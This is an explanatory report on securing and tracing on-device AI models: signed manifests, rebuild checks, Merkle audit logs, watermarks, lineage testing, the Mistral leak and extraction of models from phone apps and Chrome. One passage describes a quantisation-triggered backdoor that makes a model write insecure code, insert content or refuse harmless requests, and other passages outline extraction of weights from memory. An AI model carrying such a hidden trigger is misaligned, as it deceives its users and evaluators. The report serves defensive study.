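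An exact comparison allows no differences, so if every honest rebuild produces the same bytes, even a single edit will change the hash. The researchers therefore want llama.cpp to make the repeatable arithmetic setting its default. Rebuilding only a random sample of the file takes less computation, but is least likely to catch an attacker who changes very little.

### Letting the device maker sign

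The device maker could sign the quantised file, which would let a traveller detect a reseller's changes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls for a new signature on every model that a producer derives from another, including by quantisation.

A device maker that quantises a model could also alter it to recommend its partners' hotels whenever somebody asks for directions. It could sign the altered file as easily as a faithful one, and the signature would verify. Liu and Tsai argue that the quantiser's signature proves where the quantised model Q came from, but not whether Q is a faithful version of the original model W.

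The device maker could add a signed statement about how it made the file. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, in which a party vouches for a file with a particular hash, from provenance claims, in which it states the process and inputs that produced the file. It also describes chains of signatures that link a derived model to its parent. A provenance claim is more useful here, but it is still the device maker's own account. CoSAI expects customers to stop trusting anyone who makes a false claim, but someone first has to find out that the claim is false.

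Several formats already exist for such statements. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and has not adopted it. Under the proposal, the quantiser signs a record that links the hash of the quantised file to the hash of the original and gives the rounding error in each layer. A verifier can then reject a file with unusually large errors, but small targeted edits of the kind that Liu and Tsai tested could pass that check.

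OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* describes an SBOM-style inventory for AI models. A quantised model's entry should name the model it came from and can also list the tools, hardware and steps involved. SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, can also describe quantisation as a kind of build. Its records rely on a trusted build platform to report accurately. Relying on the platform makes sense when an independent company runs it, but a device maker that quantises models on its own servers would be vouching for itself.

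| Format | Original model | Recipe | Calibration data | Build environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Hash and signature | Name of the method | No field | Name and hash of the quantising program |
| OWASP CycloneDX | Entry under "ancestors" | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| SLSA | Dependency, on a best-effort basis | Required if the platform's user sets it | Dependency, on a best-effort basis | Optional if the platform sets it |

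The draft's hash of the quantising program identifies which program ran, but someone with a different computer can't use it to build an equivalent one. None of the formats requires everything that Liu and Tsai needed to rebuild a file. SLSA and CycloneDX can record most of it, so an industry group could probably agree on a list of compulsory entries without creating a new format.

### A manifest that others can test

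Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs: the hash of the original weights, the exact recipe, the hash of the calibration file, the other components and the build environment. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantisation and publish signed reports in a transparency log, stating whether their file matched. Ordinary users would look up these reports instead of repeating the quantisation themselves. As long as honest rebuilds agree, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file.

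The proposal suits open models such as Qwen, since anyone can download the original weights. A licensor won't want to give its weights to volunteers, but the developer of the translation model already has them and can rebuild the quantised model using the device maker's manifest and calibration file. It should compare the rebuilt model with the file from a translator bought in a shop, because a dishonest device maker could send it a clean file and ship another. If the translators encrypt their models, the developer will also need the decryption key. Travellers would have to trust the developer's report of the result, but they already rely on the developer for the model.

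Rebuilding can't detect a model that was malicious before quantisation. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who trains a model can make it behave normally at full precision and misbehave once an honest user converts it to GGUF. An independent rebuilder would repeat the conversion, get the same harmful file and report a match.

Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this on three language models and nine GGUF types. They report an effect of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt with the published code on a smaller model didn't produce a working attack, so the attack may not transfer easily to every model.

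A licensor has little to fear from this attack, because it trained the model itself. The attack matters more to a device maker that builds a product on a stranger's weights. Testing the full-precision model would reveal very little, so the device maker should test the quantised file it intends to ship. It should also check the calibration file, because the manifest identifies that file but doesn't show whether someone chose its contents to skew the quantisation.

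### Permitted and forbidden changes

Suppose the developer's licence allows the device maker to compress the model to 4 bits but forbids all other changes. The developer buys one of the maker's translation devices, hashes the model inside and gets a different hash from the one it signed. This doesn't show whether the maker broke the licence, because the permitted compression changes the hash even if the maker did nothing else.

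| What the device maker did | Matches the signed original? | Matches a rebuild from the manifest? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 4 bits and recorded everything | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed to 4 bits but didn't record the environment | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Compressed to 2 bits and recorded everything | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned the model first and didn't declare it | No | No | No |
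| Compressed to 4 bits, then edited some weights | No | No | No |

A rebuild separates most of these cases, but the licence terms still have to be checked. The 2-bit model matches its manifest because the device maker recorded the compression honestly, but the agreement didn't allow that compression. In the second case, the device maker kept to the agreement on compression but may still fail the test.

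The licence could remove much of this uncertainty. NVIDIA's evaluation licence calls for a prominent notice on altered files, but the notice need not describe the changes. A developer's licence could also list the quantising recipes it allows, specify the program's version and settings, and require a signed manifest and the calibration file with every release. If a rebuild then didn't match the released file, the developer could ask the device maker to explain the difference or supply a file that does match, and treat a refusal as a breach without having to prove tampering.

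None of this helps the developer to find stolen copies. CoSAI lists detecting unauthorised distribution among the benefits of signing, but its example is about a company that signs everything it releases so that nobody can pass off another model as the company's own. A thief who copies the translation model doesn't need to put the developer's name on it. If the thief quantises the stolen weights with their own recipe, the result has a new hash, so searching the internet for the old one won't find it.

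## What watermarks and audit trails showed when a Mistral model leaked

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unfamiliar language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. An anonymous user on the forum 4chan linked to them the same day. On one benchmark, the model came close to GPT-4, then the strongest model available. People soon suspected that miqu-1-70b belonged to Mistral, a French AI company. VentureBeat reported that it used Mistral's prompt format, and "miqu" could be short for "Mistral quantized".

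Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the suspicion on X a few days later, writing that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers.

Mensch didn't explain how Mistral had traced the leak. The watermark may have identified the customer, but if Mistral put the same mark in every copy, it would show only that the model was Mistral's. Mistral may also have sent that version to only one customer, or the employee may have confessed. A mark in a customer's copy could at best identify the customer, so Mistral probably had some other reason to blame an employee.

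Mistral apparently had no plans to have the files removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch commented on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution". When a user argued in the discussion *Ethical issue(s)* that the model should be removed, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent.

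Commenters in *Might consider attribution*, the discussion that Mensch had started, wrote that users had already converted the leaked model back to 16 bits several times. This makes the file larger, but the weights stay rounded and the originals can't be recovered. One commenter asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Mensch described the leaked version as both quantised and watermarked, which suggests not, but nobody in the discussion reported a test.

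Someone else made a 103-billion-parameter model by interleaving miqu's layers with copies of the same layers. Its page, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, also lists two 120-billion-parameter versions, one of which merges miqu with a different model. Mistral could not have found any of these versions by searching for the hash of the file it gave its customer.

### Chaining the entries

A record of who received which version would narrow the search after a leak. But a customer accused on the strength of that record will want to know that the licensor didn't edit it afterwards. Suppose the translation model's developer and its partners keep this one:

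| Entry | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Developer signs version 1 |
| 2 | Device maker receives version 1 |
| 3 | Device maker quantises it to 4 bits |
| 4 | Device maker signs the quantised file |
| 5 | Factory installs it on 20,000 translators |
| 6 | Factory installs it on 30,000 translators |
| 7 | Reseller receives its first shipment |
| 8 | Developer signs version 2 |

The simplest way to make tampering visible is to chain the entries, so that each one includes the hash of the entry before it. If the device maker owes a royalty on every translator, it might later want to change the 30,000 in entry 6 to 10,000. The hash of entry 6 would then no longer match the one stored in entry 7. The device maker could rewrite entries 7 and 8 to fit, but that would change the hash of entry 8, and the developer would notice if it had written down the old one. A chain therefore protects the record only if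 somebody other than the record keeper holds a recent hash.

Long hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million entries, the developer may have to recompute nearly a million hashes.

### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs, much as Sentry does with blocks of weights. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify such a tree for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They define the hashes as follows, where || means joining two pieces of data end to end:

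- Hash of an entry = HASH(0 || entry)
- Hash of a pair = HASH(1 || left hash || right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. With eight entries, the tree has four levels:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Groups of four | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

The root depends on every entry, so the developer only needs to keep that one hash. To check that entry 3, the quantisation, is in the log, the developer can use an inclusion proof. The log operator sends entry 3 and the hashes H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The developer hashes the entry to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H3–4, combines that with H1–2 to get H1–4, and combines that with H5–8 to get the root. If the result equals the root it already holds, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the operator sent it.

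Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold and adds one hash to an inclusion proof. The proof needs three hashes for a log of eight entries, 10 for 1,024 entries and 20 for 1,048,576 entries. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the log has grown to eight entries. If the developer saved the root at four entries, it already has H1–4. The operator sends H5–8, and the developer combines the two hashes and checks the result against the new root. If the developer saved the root at six entries, the operator sends H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The developer combines the first two to reproduce the old root, then uses all three to reproduce the new one. If the device maker had altered entry 6 after the developer saved the old root, no set of hashes would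 produce both roots. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

These proofs are fast enough for routine use. Crosby and Wallach report in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that such a tree handled more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits per second.

An operator can still cheat by keeping two trees, showing the reseller one with 30,000 translators in entry 6 and the developer one with 10,000. Each tree would pass every test its viewer ran. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their specification includes no defence against it, so they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The developer and the reseller could detect the cheating by comparing roots, but only if they thought to do so.

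### Events that never reach the log

A Merkle tree can reveal changes to the entries it contains, but it can't show that the record is complete. If the factory installs the model on another 5,000 translators and nobody records it, the tree's hashes and proofs will still be valid.

Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to address this problem. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which would give the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log every one. The same approach could work for a translator that has to contact the developer's server, since the server could refuse unlogged models. But it wouldn't stop an unlogged copy on a traveller's laptop from translating.

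The difficulty grows when the device holder writes the log. Crosby and Wallach designed their system for an untrusted operator. It relies on auditors to keep making the operator prove that logged events are still present and that the log agrees with what it showed earlier. Neither proof reveals an event that the operator never logged, or one that it rewrote before anyone else held a root that covered it. A traveller who controls the log on their own translator can exploit both gaps.

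Suppose a translator logs each time it loads the model and sends the developer the latest root whenever it goes online. It last went online after entry 120, and the traveller has since loaded the model 80 more times. If the traveller controls the logging software, they can delete those 80 entries and write 30 harmless ones. When the translator reconnects, the log has 150 entries and passes the consistency check, because the first 120 are unchanged. Connecting more often reduces the number of entries the traveller can rewrite, but if the translator never goes online, the developer has no root to compare with.

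The traveller may not need to alter the log. If they read an unencrypted model from the storage chip while the translator is switched off, the logging program isn't running to record it.

### A right to inspect

Some licensors also reserve the right to inspect their customers. Mistral AI's additional terms for customers who run its products on their own infrastructure require them to send a detailed count of their usage every quarter. Mistral or an outside auditor may also inspect them once a year, on ten business days' notice and at Mistral's expense. The customer must provide documents and grant access to its premises and computer systems. The right to inspect lasts for a year after the terms end.

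An audit clause lets an auditor look for things that nobody logged, such as a second copy on a test server or in a backup, or a whole department missing from the customer's usage reports. The clause also gives the licensor a remedy against a customer who refuses to cooperate, even without proof that the customer copied anything.

But a customer can delete a file within ten business days, and an auditor in the customer's offices won't see an employee's computer at home. An audit clause works better for the device maker than for the travellers, since no developer will inspect 50,000 travellers. The clause also binds only the parties who agreed to it. Mistral may have had rights against its customer in 2024, but the people who downloaded miqu from Hugging Face had signed no agreement with Mistral.

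### A different mark for each customer

A licensor can make a leak easier to trace by giving each customer a slightly different model. This kind of watermark is useful only once a copy turns up, whereas some systems check a watermark before they let a model run. Suppose the developer has 100 device makers as customers and again uses twenty nonsense phrases as its watermark. For each customer, the developer randomly picks one of two possible translations for each phrase, which gives 2^20, or about a million, possible patterns.

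If a pirated model appears, the developer enters the twenty phrases and looks for the customer whose pattern matches the answers. The chance that a particular innocent customer's pattern matches all twenty is about one in a million. The developer only needs a way to use the pirated model, not its weights.

Fine-tuning, merging or heavy quantisation may weaken the mark by changing some of the twenty answers, and whoever runs the copy could block nonsense phrases altogether. The developer might therefore accept sixteen matches out of twenty. Any one innocent customer has only a 0.6% chance of reaching sixteen, but the developer is comparing the copy with 99 innocent customers, and the chance that at least one of them reaches sixteen is about 44%. A longer pattern largely removes this risk. With 200 phrases and the same 80% requirement, the chance of a coincidental match is far below one in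 a billion.

Customers who mix their copies of the model can be harder to trace. Two customers' patterns will agree on about ten of the twenty phrases, so the mixed model might match each of them on only about fifteen. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the other 98 customers also matches on fifteen or more by luck. A longer pattern helps here too, but the developer would have to design it to handle mixtures.

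Even a perfect match shows only whose copy leaked. A hacker might have stolen it from the customer, or a contractor might have taken it from a backup. The developer also made all 100 copies, so a customer can reasonably ask whether someone there leaked this one. An audit trail helps with part of this dispute. Before delivery, the developer could record two hashes for each customer in a public log, one of the customer's file and one of its secret pattern combined with a long random number so that nobody can guess the pattern. The developer could then prove that it hadn't invented the pattern after the leak, but it still couldn't rule out a leak from its own office.

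Individual marks also make signing more work, because each marked model needs its own manifest. A hundred versions for a hundred device makers is manageable, but to find out which traveller copied the model, the developer would need 50,000 versions and a record of who bought each translator.

### Testing for common descent

A licensor that never marked its model can still compare the model's weights with those of a suspect model. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free program released in April 2026, estimates whether two models share an origin. It works on transformers, the usual design for language models, and needs both models' weights for a full comparison.

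The first stage compares the models' configurations, including the number and size of their layers. If these match closely enough, the program reports a confirmed match without examining the weights. Otherwise it goes on to a second stage, which computes five signals:

| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding Anchor Similarity | How the numbers that represent different pieces of text relate to one another |
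| Embedding Norm Distribution | The overall sizes of those sets of numbers, which reflect how common words are |
| Norm Layer Fingerprint | Small layers that keep values in range and change little during fine-tuning |
| Layer Energy Profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer |
| Weight-Value Cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of corresponding layers |

The program combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1. It ignores tokenizer similarity because developers often reuse a tokenizer when they train a new model. Cisco points out that StableLM and Pythia, for example, share a tokenizer but not weights.

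Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision (the share of reported matches that were real) and 94.6% recall (the share of real relationships found). The kit found every pair in which one model was just a fine-tuned or quantised version of the other, which is encouraging for a licensor looking for copies like miqu.

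The kit got four pairs wrong, and the percentages imply that it missed three real relationships and reported one that didn't exist. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. This explains the missed relationships better than the false match. Cisco also used the same 111 pairs to set the weight of each signal, so the kit may do worse on other models.

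The first stage is the riskier one for anyone making an accusation. If Mistral and another company had each retrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, their models would normally have the same configuration, so the kit could confirm a match before comparing any weights. Both models would descend from Meta's model, but the match would be no evidence that the other company had copied Mistral's work. A company that trained its own weights from scratch using a published design could face the same problem, although the kit did correctly separate Llama 2 from open_llama, an independent reproduction. A licensor should therefore rely on the score from the weights and compare the suspect model with other descendants of the same base model.

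*Models Don't Have Passports*, the later study by Cisco and the company VAIL, used only the weight score. The researchers took 22 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry and found each one's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184 models. On average, 20.9% of the neighbours were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue. That is about three of the 15, where chance would give about two. For Nemotron models descended from Llama, the figure was zero.

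The pattern is clear across the group, but it isn't enough to identify a single model's parent with much confidence. The study treats similarity as a reason to investigate further, and calls two models related only when that is supported by documents, a check of the actual weights files or an authoritative outside analysis. Cisco's documentation likewise describes the kit's results as strong evidence but "not absolute proof". A licensor could use a high score to justify demanding training records or exercising an audit right.

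### Composer 2 and Kimi

Cisco gives Cursor's Composer 2 as an example of why companies need to know where models come from. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer discovered this within hours by looking at the tool's network traffic, where the model's name included "kimi-k2p5".

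Cisco's kit couldn't have shown whether Cursor's model was built on Kimi K2.5, because it needs the weights and Cursor's customers had access only to an online service. VAIL's method compares behaviour, but it uses a model's raw output scores, which a commercial service may not provide. The evidence was a label that Cursor could easily have changed. Cursor soon confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes further training, first on a large amount of code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. According to one of Cursor's executives, the company's own training accounted for about three quarters of the total compute.

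Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights under a licence that permits commercial use, though a model built on another without disclosure is easy to mistake for a stolen one. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership".

It is less clear whether Cursor had to credit Kimi from the start. Moonshot's modified MIT licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met this requirement at launch. But the partnership may have had different terms, and neither company's statement settles the question. Even a perfect lineage test couldn't have answered it, because the answer depends on a contract.

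## Models copied from phone apps and from Chrome

Everyone who installs a phone app with an AI model inside it receives the model file, so copying the model doesn't require an insider like the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large-scale study of how many developers protect these files. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Of these, 1,468 ran AI models on the phone, and 602 of those (41%) stored the models unencrypted. Copying an unencrypted model took little more than downloading the app and unpacking it.

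### Counting the models

The researchers' program, ModelXRay, searched each app for the software libraries that run AI models, and for files whose names or folders suggested a model. To identify encrypted models, it measured each file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are. Entropy ranges from 0 bits per byte, for a file that repeats a single byte value, to 8, for a file that uses all 256 possible values equally often. Good encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models score almost 8, while unencrypted ones typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. ModelXRay used a threshold of 7.99. Compressed files also score high, so it ruled those out by checking the file type.

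In a test on 438 apps, ModelXRay missed 30 of the 219 that used AI, or 14%. The paper gives 6.8%, which is 30 divided by all 438. ModelXRay raised no false alarms in that test and three in a later sample of 100, so the collection probably contained somewhat more than 1,468 AI apps.

Encryption was much more common in the Chinese stores. Sun and colleagues' slides show that 66% of the AI apps in 360 Mobile Assistant encrypted their models, compared with 49% in Tencent My App and 26% on Google Play. (The paper's text gives 59% for Tencent, but the slides list 78 of 159 apps, which is 49%.) Overall, 41% of the AI apps left their models unprotected, but that figure mostly reflects 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied 77% of the apps. On Google Play, 74% of the AI apps left their models unprotected.

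Part of the difference may come from the models' suppliers. More than 79% of the apps that used software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face recognition, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those that used TensorFlow, Google's free framework.

An unencrypted model isn't always worth stealing, though. Training a model is expensive, so developers commonly use free ones from TFHub, a public collection, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). Anyone who copies one of those from an app could have downloaded it for free. Many of the 602 unprotected apps probably use such models.

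### Testing the encryption

The researchers then picked 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models and spent up to two hours on each. They got the AI feature to run in only 29, partly because many of the others were loan or banking apps that required a local bank account. They recovered readable models from 18 of the 29.

The totals in the paper's table, 18 of 29 apps, come to 62%, but the paper gives 66% and the slides round the result to two thirds. The table's rows for the different AI frameworks add up to 19 of 30, perhaps because one app used two frameworks, but that is still only 63%. The 62% figure doesn't describe encrypted apps in general, because the researchers favoured apps with widely shared models and learned little about the protection in the 53 apps whose AI features never ran. They also kept their tool simple on purpose, so a more skilled attacker would probably have succeeded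 on more of the 29 apps.

Eighteen successes affected 347 apps, or 40% of the 866 apps with encrypted models (the paper gives 43%). The number is so high because many developers license the same models from the same few suppliers. The most widely shared encrypted model, which checks that the camera is looking at a live person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. A thief needs to copy it from only one of those apps, so the supplier can't rely on its more careful customers to protect it.

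A few developers had taken extra precautions. The developer of a loan app encrypted its models one by one, packed them together and encrypted the package again. The maker of a malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model took as input, hoping this would make a copy useless. The researchers recovered the loan app's models and the malware detector's list.

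### Why the phone has to decrypt

A second layer of encryption doesn't help much, because the phone has to remove every layer before it can use the model. At each step, a model multiplies its input by its weights and adds up the results. If a weight is 0.31 and the input is 2, the phone has to compute 0.62, and it can't do this with a scrambled version of 0.31. The weights are therefore readable in the phone's memory while the model runs, and someone who controls the phone can copy them. Apps often left the decrypted model in memory after they had finished with it, which gave an attacker more time to copy it. Erasing it promptly would shorten that time, but the model could still be copied while it runs.

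The encryption that phone makers provide has the same limit. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Samsung's Knox ships models encrypted and decrypts them in the device's memory when the app needs them. Apple's Core ML works in a similar way.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for real applications. It is more practical to decrypt the model only inside the phone's secure hardware, as *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes for language models.

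Encryption at rest is still worth having, because a thief can automatically unpack thousands of apps that lack it. When a model is encrypted, the thief usually has to run the app, and may have to register an account or find the right feature first. Nayan and colleagues conclude that even ordinary encryption is highly effective against large-scale copying. This helps app developers as a group much more than it helps a licensor with one valuable model, who has to worry about a thief willing to spend two hours extracting it.

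A copied model may also be hard to use. Nayan and colleagues point out that the thief has to work out what input the model takes and what its output means. This is a weak defence for models that take a familiar kind of input, such as photographs. More than 81% of the apps in the 2020 study contained models that someone could use directly.

### Newer measurements

The 2026 survey of phone AI by Huang and colleagues describes many attacks and defences but doesn't repeat the count of apps. The best newer figures come from *THEMIS*, in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sought to let app stores watermark models that developers had already released. They collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and looked for models in TFLite, a Google format for small devices. They found 403 apps with 1,345 readable models and 21 encrypted models, so more than 98% of the models had no encryption.

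The newer count isn't comparable with the one from 2020, although it looks far worse. It covers a single format and only image-related app categories, and it counts models instead of apps. It may also have missed encrypted models, because the search relied on the usual file names and a developer who encrypts a model may well rename it too. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 AI apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention.

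The success rates are easier to compare, because the THEMIS researchers tried both methods on the same apps. The 2020 method recovered 33% of the encrypted models and their own recovered 90%, which works out at 7 and 19 of the 21, a small sample. DeMistify, a tool from 2024, extracts models from apps automatically and got 82.73% of them to run, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025).

Defenders have put more work into obfuscation, which rearranges a model so that its stored weights make little sense on their own. The survey by Huang and colleagues includes DynaMO, a research system that reduced the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory. Obfuscation has much the same problem as encryption. The rearranged model must still give the original answers, so whatever restores the right calculation has to be present while the model runs, and a patient attacker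 can look for it then.

A determined thief can probably copy an encrypted app model more easily now than in 2020. It is unclear whether developers have become better at encrypting them.

### The weights file in Chrome

Language models have also changed how models reach the device. An image classifier may take up a few megabytes, so every app can carry its own. A language model takes up gigabytes, so installing a separate one for each feature would be impractical, according to *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025). Google instead installs one copy of Gemini Nano, which many features share. Some features add LoRA weights, a small set of adjustments that specialises the model for a task such as proofreading.

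Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser manages its AI model. The download normally starts when a web page first requests an AI feature that needs the model. Chrome tests the computer's graphics chip to choose between a version with about 4 billion parameters and one with about 2 billion. It checks for a new version each time the browser starts. If there is one, Chrome downloads the whole model again in the background and then switches to it. If the disk fills up, Chrome deletes the model.

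Many users discovered Chrome's multi-gigabyte weights.bin file only when they noticed the missing disk space. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) explains that the file was Gemini Nano, not the spyware some people online had suspected. Google replied that in February it had begun giving users a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads.

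*What does Gemini think about your brand?*, a blog post by the search-marketing firm DEJAN, puts the weights file at 3 GB. The firm also opened a settings file in Chrome's user-data folder and reconstructed the instructions that Gemini Nano receives when it checks a page for scams. The folder belongs to the computer's user, who can open, copy or delete its contents. Google's page on model management doesn't mention encrypting the weights.

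Google doesn't explain on that page how Chrome verifies the model, but Chrome very probably checks Google's signature when the model arrives. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, delivers some parts of the browser separately as "components", and Debian's copy of the code includes a component installer for the on-device model. Chromium's documentation describes a package format, CRX, for delivering components. The current version of CRX carries a digital signature that identifies the publisher, according to Omaha Consulting's *Chromium Updater ("Omaha 4") Tutorial*.

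This protects the user from a third party who tampers with the download, but it doesn't show whether Chrome checks the unpacked weights again before each use. If it doesn't, another program on the computer could alter them after installation, and the package's signature wouldn't reveal the change.

### The same model on Android

On Android phones, Gemini Nano runs in AICore, a service of the operating system. Apps send requests to AICore and receive answers, but they don't get the weights. Google says that AICore is isolated from most other software on the phone, and that only a full update of Android can change the short list of exceptions. AICore can't connect to the internet directly, so it downloads models through Private Compute Services, a separate open-source app.

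That app offers an ordinary download for files such as updated AI models. It also offers Protected Download, which, according to Google, uses a transparency log to confirm that Google officially provides a file. If AICore uses Protected Download for Gemini Nano, the phone gets more assurance than from a signature alone, because an altered model signed with a stolen key would also need an entry in the log. Google likewise argues that a log for its Android apps and Pixel system software can expose unauthorised changes even in correctly signed files.

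| | Chrome on a computer | AICore on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the model | File on the user's disk | Managed by a system service |
| Obstacle to copying | Little beyond finding the file | The phone's own protections |
| Updates | Whole new model, through Chrome | Through Private Compute Services |
| Check on delivery | Very probably a signature | Transparency log, if AICore uses Protected Download |

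AICore makes copying harder, since a phone's owner can't normally open a system service's private files. But owners can break these restrictions on their own phones, and *TZ-LLM* gives this as a reason not to keep a valuable model in ordinary storage.

A signed update lets Chrome or the phone reject a fake model and move safely to a new version, but it has no effect on copying. The old version is still on any laptop that someone copied it to, and nothing forces that laptop to accept the update. Chrome can delete its own weights file, but it has no control over a copy in another folder.

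### What a copy is worth

Some vendors may reasonably decide to accept this risk. Sun and colleagues told 12 large companies that their apps contained readable models, and five replied. One said it was waiting for hardware that could protect models properly. Another assumed that malicious users might eventually get some of the model's data, but not in a usable form.

Copying can be expensive for companies that sell models. Face++, a Chinese supplier of face recognition, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. A licence that required each device to register online cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices. The supplier can count devices under the online licence but has no direct way to notice extra users of the offline one. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different app companies used the same licence, including one licence shared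 by 12 companies. They suspected illegal use, although some companies may have had a common owner or a contract that allowed sharing.

The researchers also estimated what a thief saves by not developing a model:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Labelling 750,000 images | $9,000 |
| Five engineers for a year | $725,000 |
| Storage and one rented GPU for a year | $38,040 |
| **Total** | **$772,040** |

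Salaries make up 94% of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the team. Sun and colleagues call their analysis of losses subjective. The estimate is also for an image model in 2020, so it is of little use for judging what a language model costs today.

The owner of a model should base its spending on protection on what it would lose from a leak, not on what the thief would save. Suppose 20 device makers each pay the developer of the translation model $50,000 a year, and three of them would stop paying if a copy got out. The leak would then cost the developer $150,000 a year. A protection that cuts the chance of a leak from 40% to 10% is worth 0.3 × $150,000, or $45,000, if the copy stays competitive for one year, and $135,000 if it stays competitive for three. A developer that replaces its model often therefore has less reason to pay for protection.

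By this reasoning, Google would probably lose little from a copy of Gemini Nano. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, and Google already gives away the weights of Gemma, a related family with versions made for phones. DEJAN considers Gemma about as capable as Gemini Nano but gives no test results. Google also replaces Gemini Nano regularly, and each new base model needs new LoRA weights, so someone with an old copy can't simply add the latest ones.

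A copy also lacks the services around the model. AICore adds safety filters and uses the phone's AI hardware, and developers can have their apps send harder requests to larger Gemini models on Google's servers. But the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome is open source, so Google can't rely on secret software to make a copy useless.

Google's terms for Android developers forbid extracting Gemini Nano. But putting the model in Chrome has helped Google reach hundreds of millions of devices, and it could hardly have done that without giving the file to people it doesn't trust.

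The argument is much weaker when the model is used for security. Of the 1,468 AI apps in the 2020 study, 872 used models that check for a live person, often to verify a customer's identity. A thief who copies such a model can test fake faces on it in private until one passes, then try the same method on the real app. The supplier may lose little in licence fees, but a bank that relies on the model could lend money to an impostor.

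## Running a model inside a phone's secure hardware

*TZ-LLM* describes a system of the same name that runs a language model inside a phone's TEE, Arm TrustZone, so the decrypted weights are never in ordinary memory, where other apps keep theirs. Its developers, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, call it the first attempt to use TrustZone to keep on-device language models secret. If a handheld translator used such a system, the traveller could translate sentences but couldn't read the weights, even after taking over the operating system.

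### TrustZone's two worlds

TrustZone divides a device into two worlds. The normal world runs Android or a similar operating system and all the user's apps. The secure world runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs, such as the one that checks fingerprints. Both share one processor, which switches between a secure and a non-secure state.

A hardware filter can reserve up to eight continuous regions of memory for the secure world and block all access to them from the normal world. The same rule applies to other chips that can read memory on their own, such as the neural processor (NPU), which speeds up AI calculations. Without this restriction, a hostile operating system could use the NPU to read the model's weights.

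Fingerprint checks need very little memory. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that TrustZone usually gets 16 to 64 MB. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, needs about 8 GB even at 8 bits per weight. A phone could reserve that much for the secure world when it starts, but its other apps would permanently lose that memory, and phones have at most about 24 GB in total.

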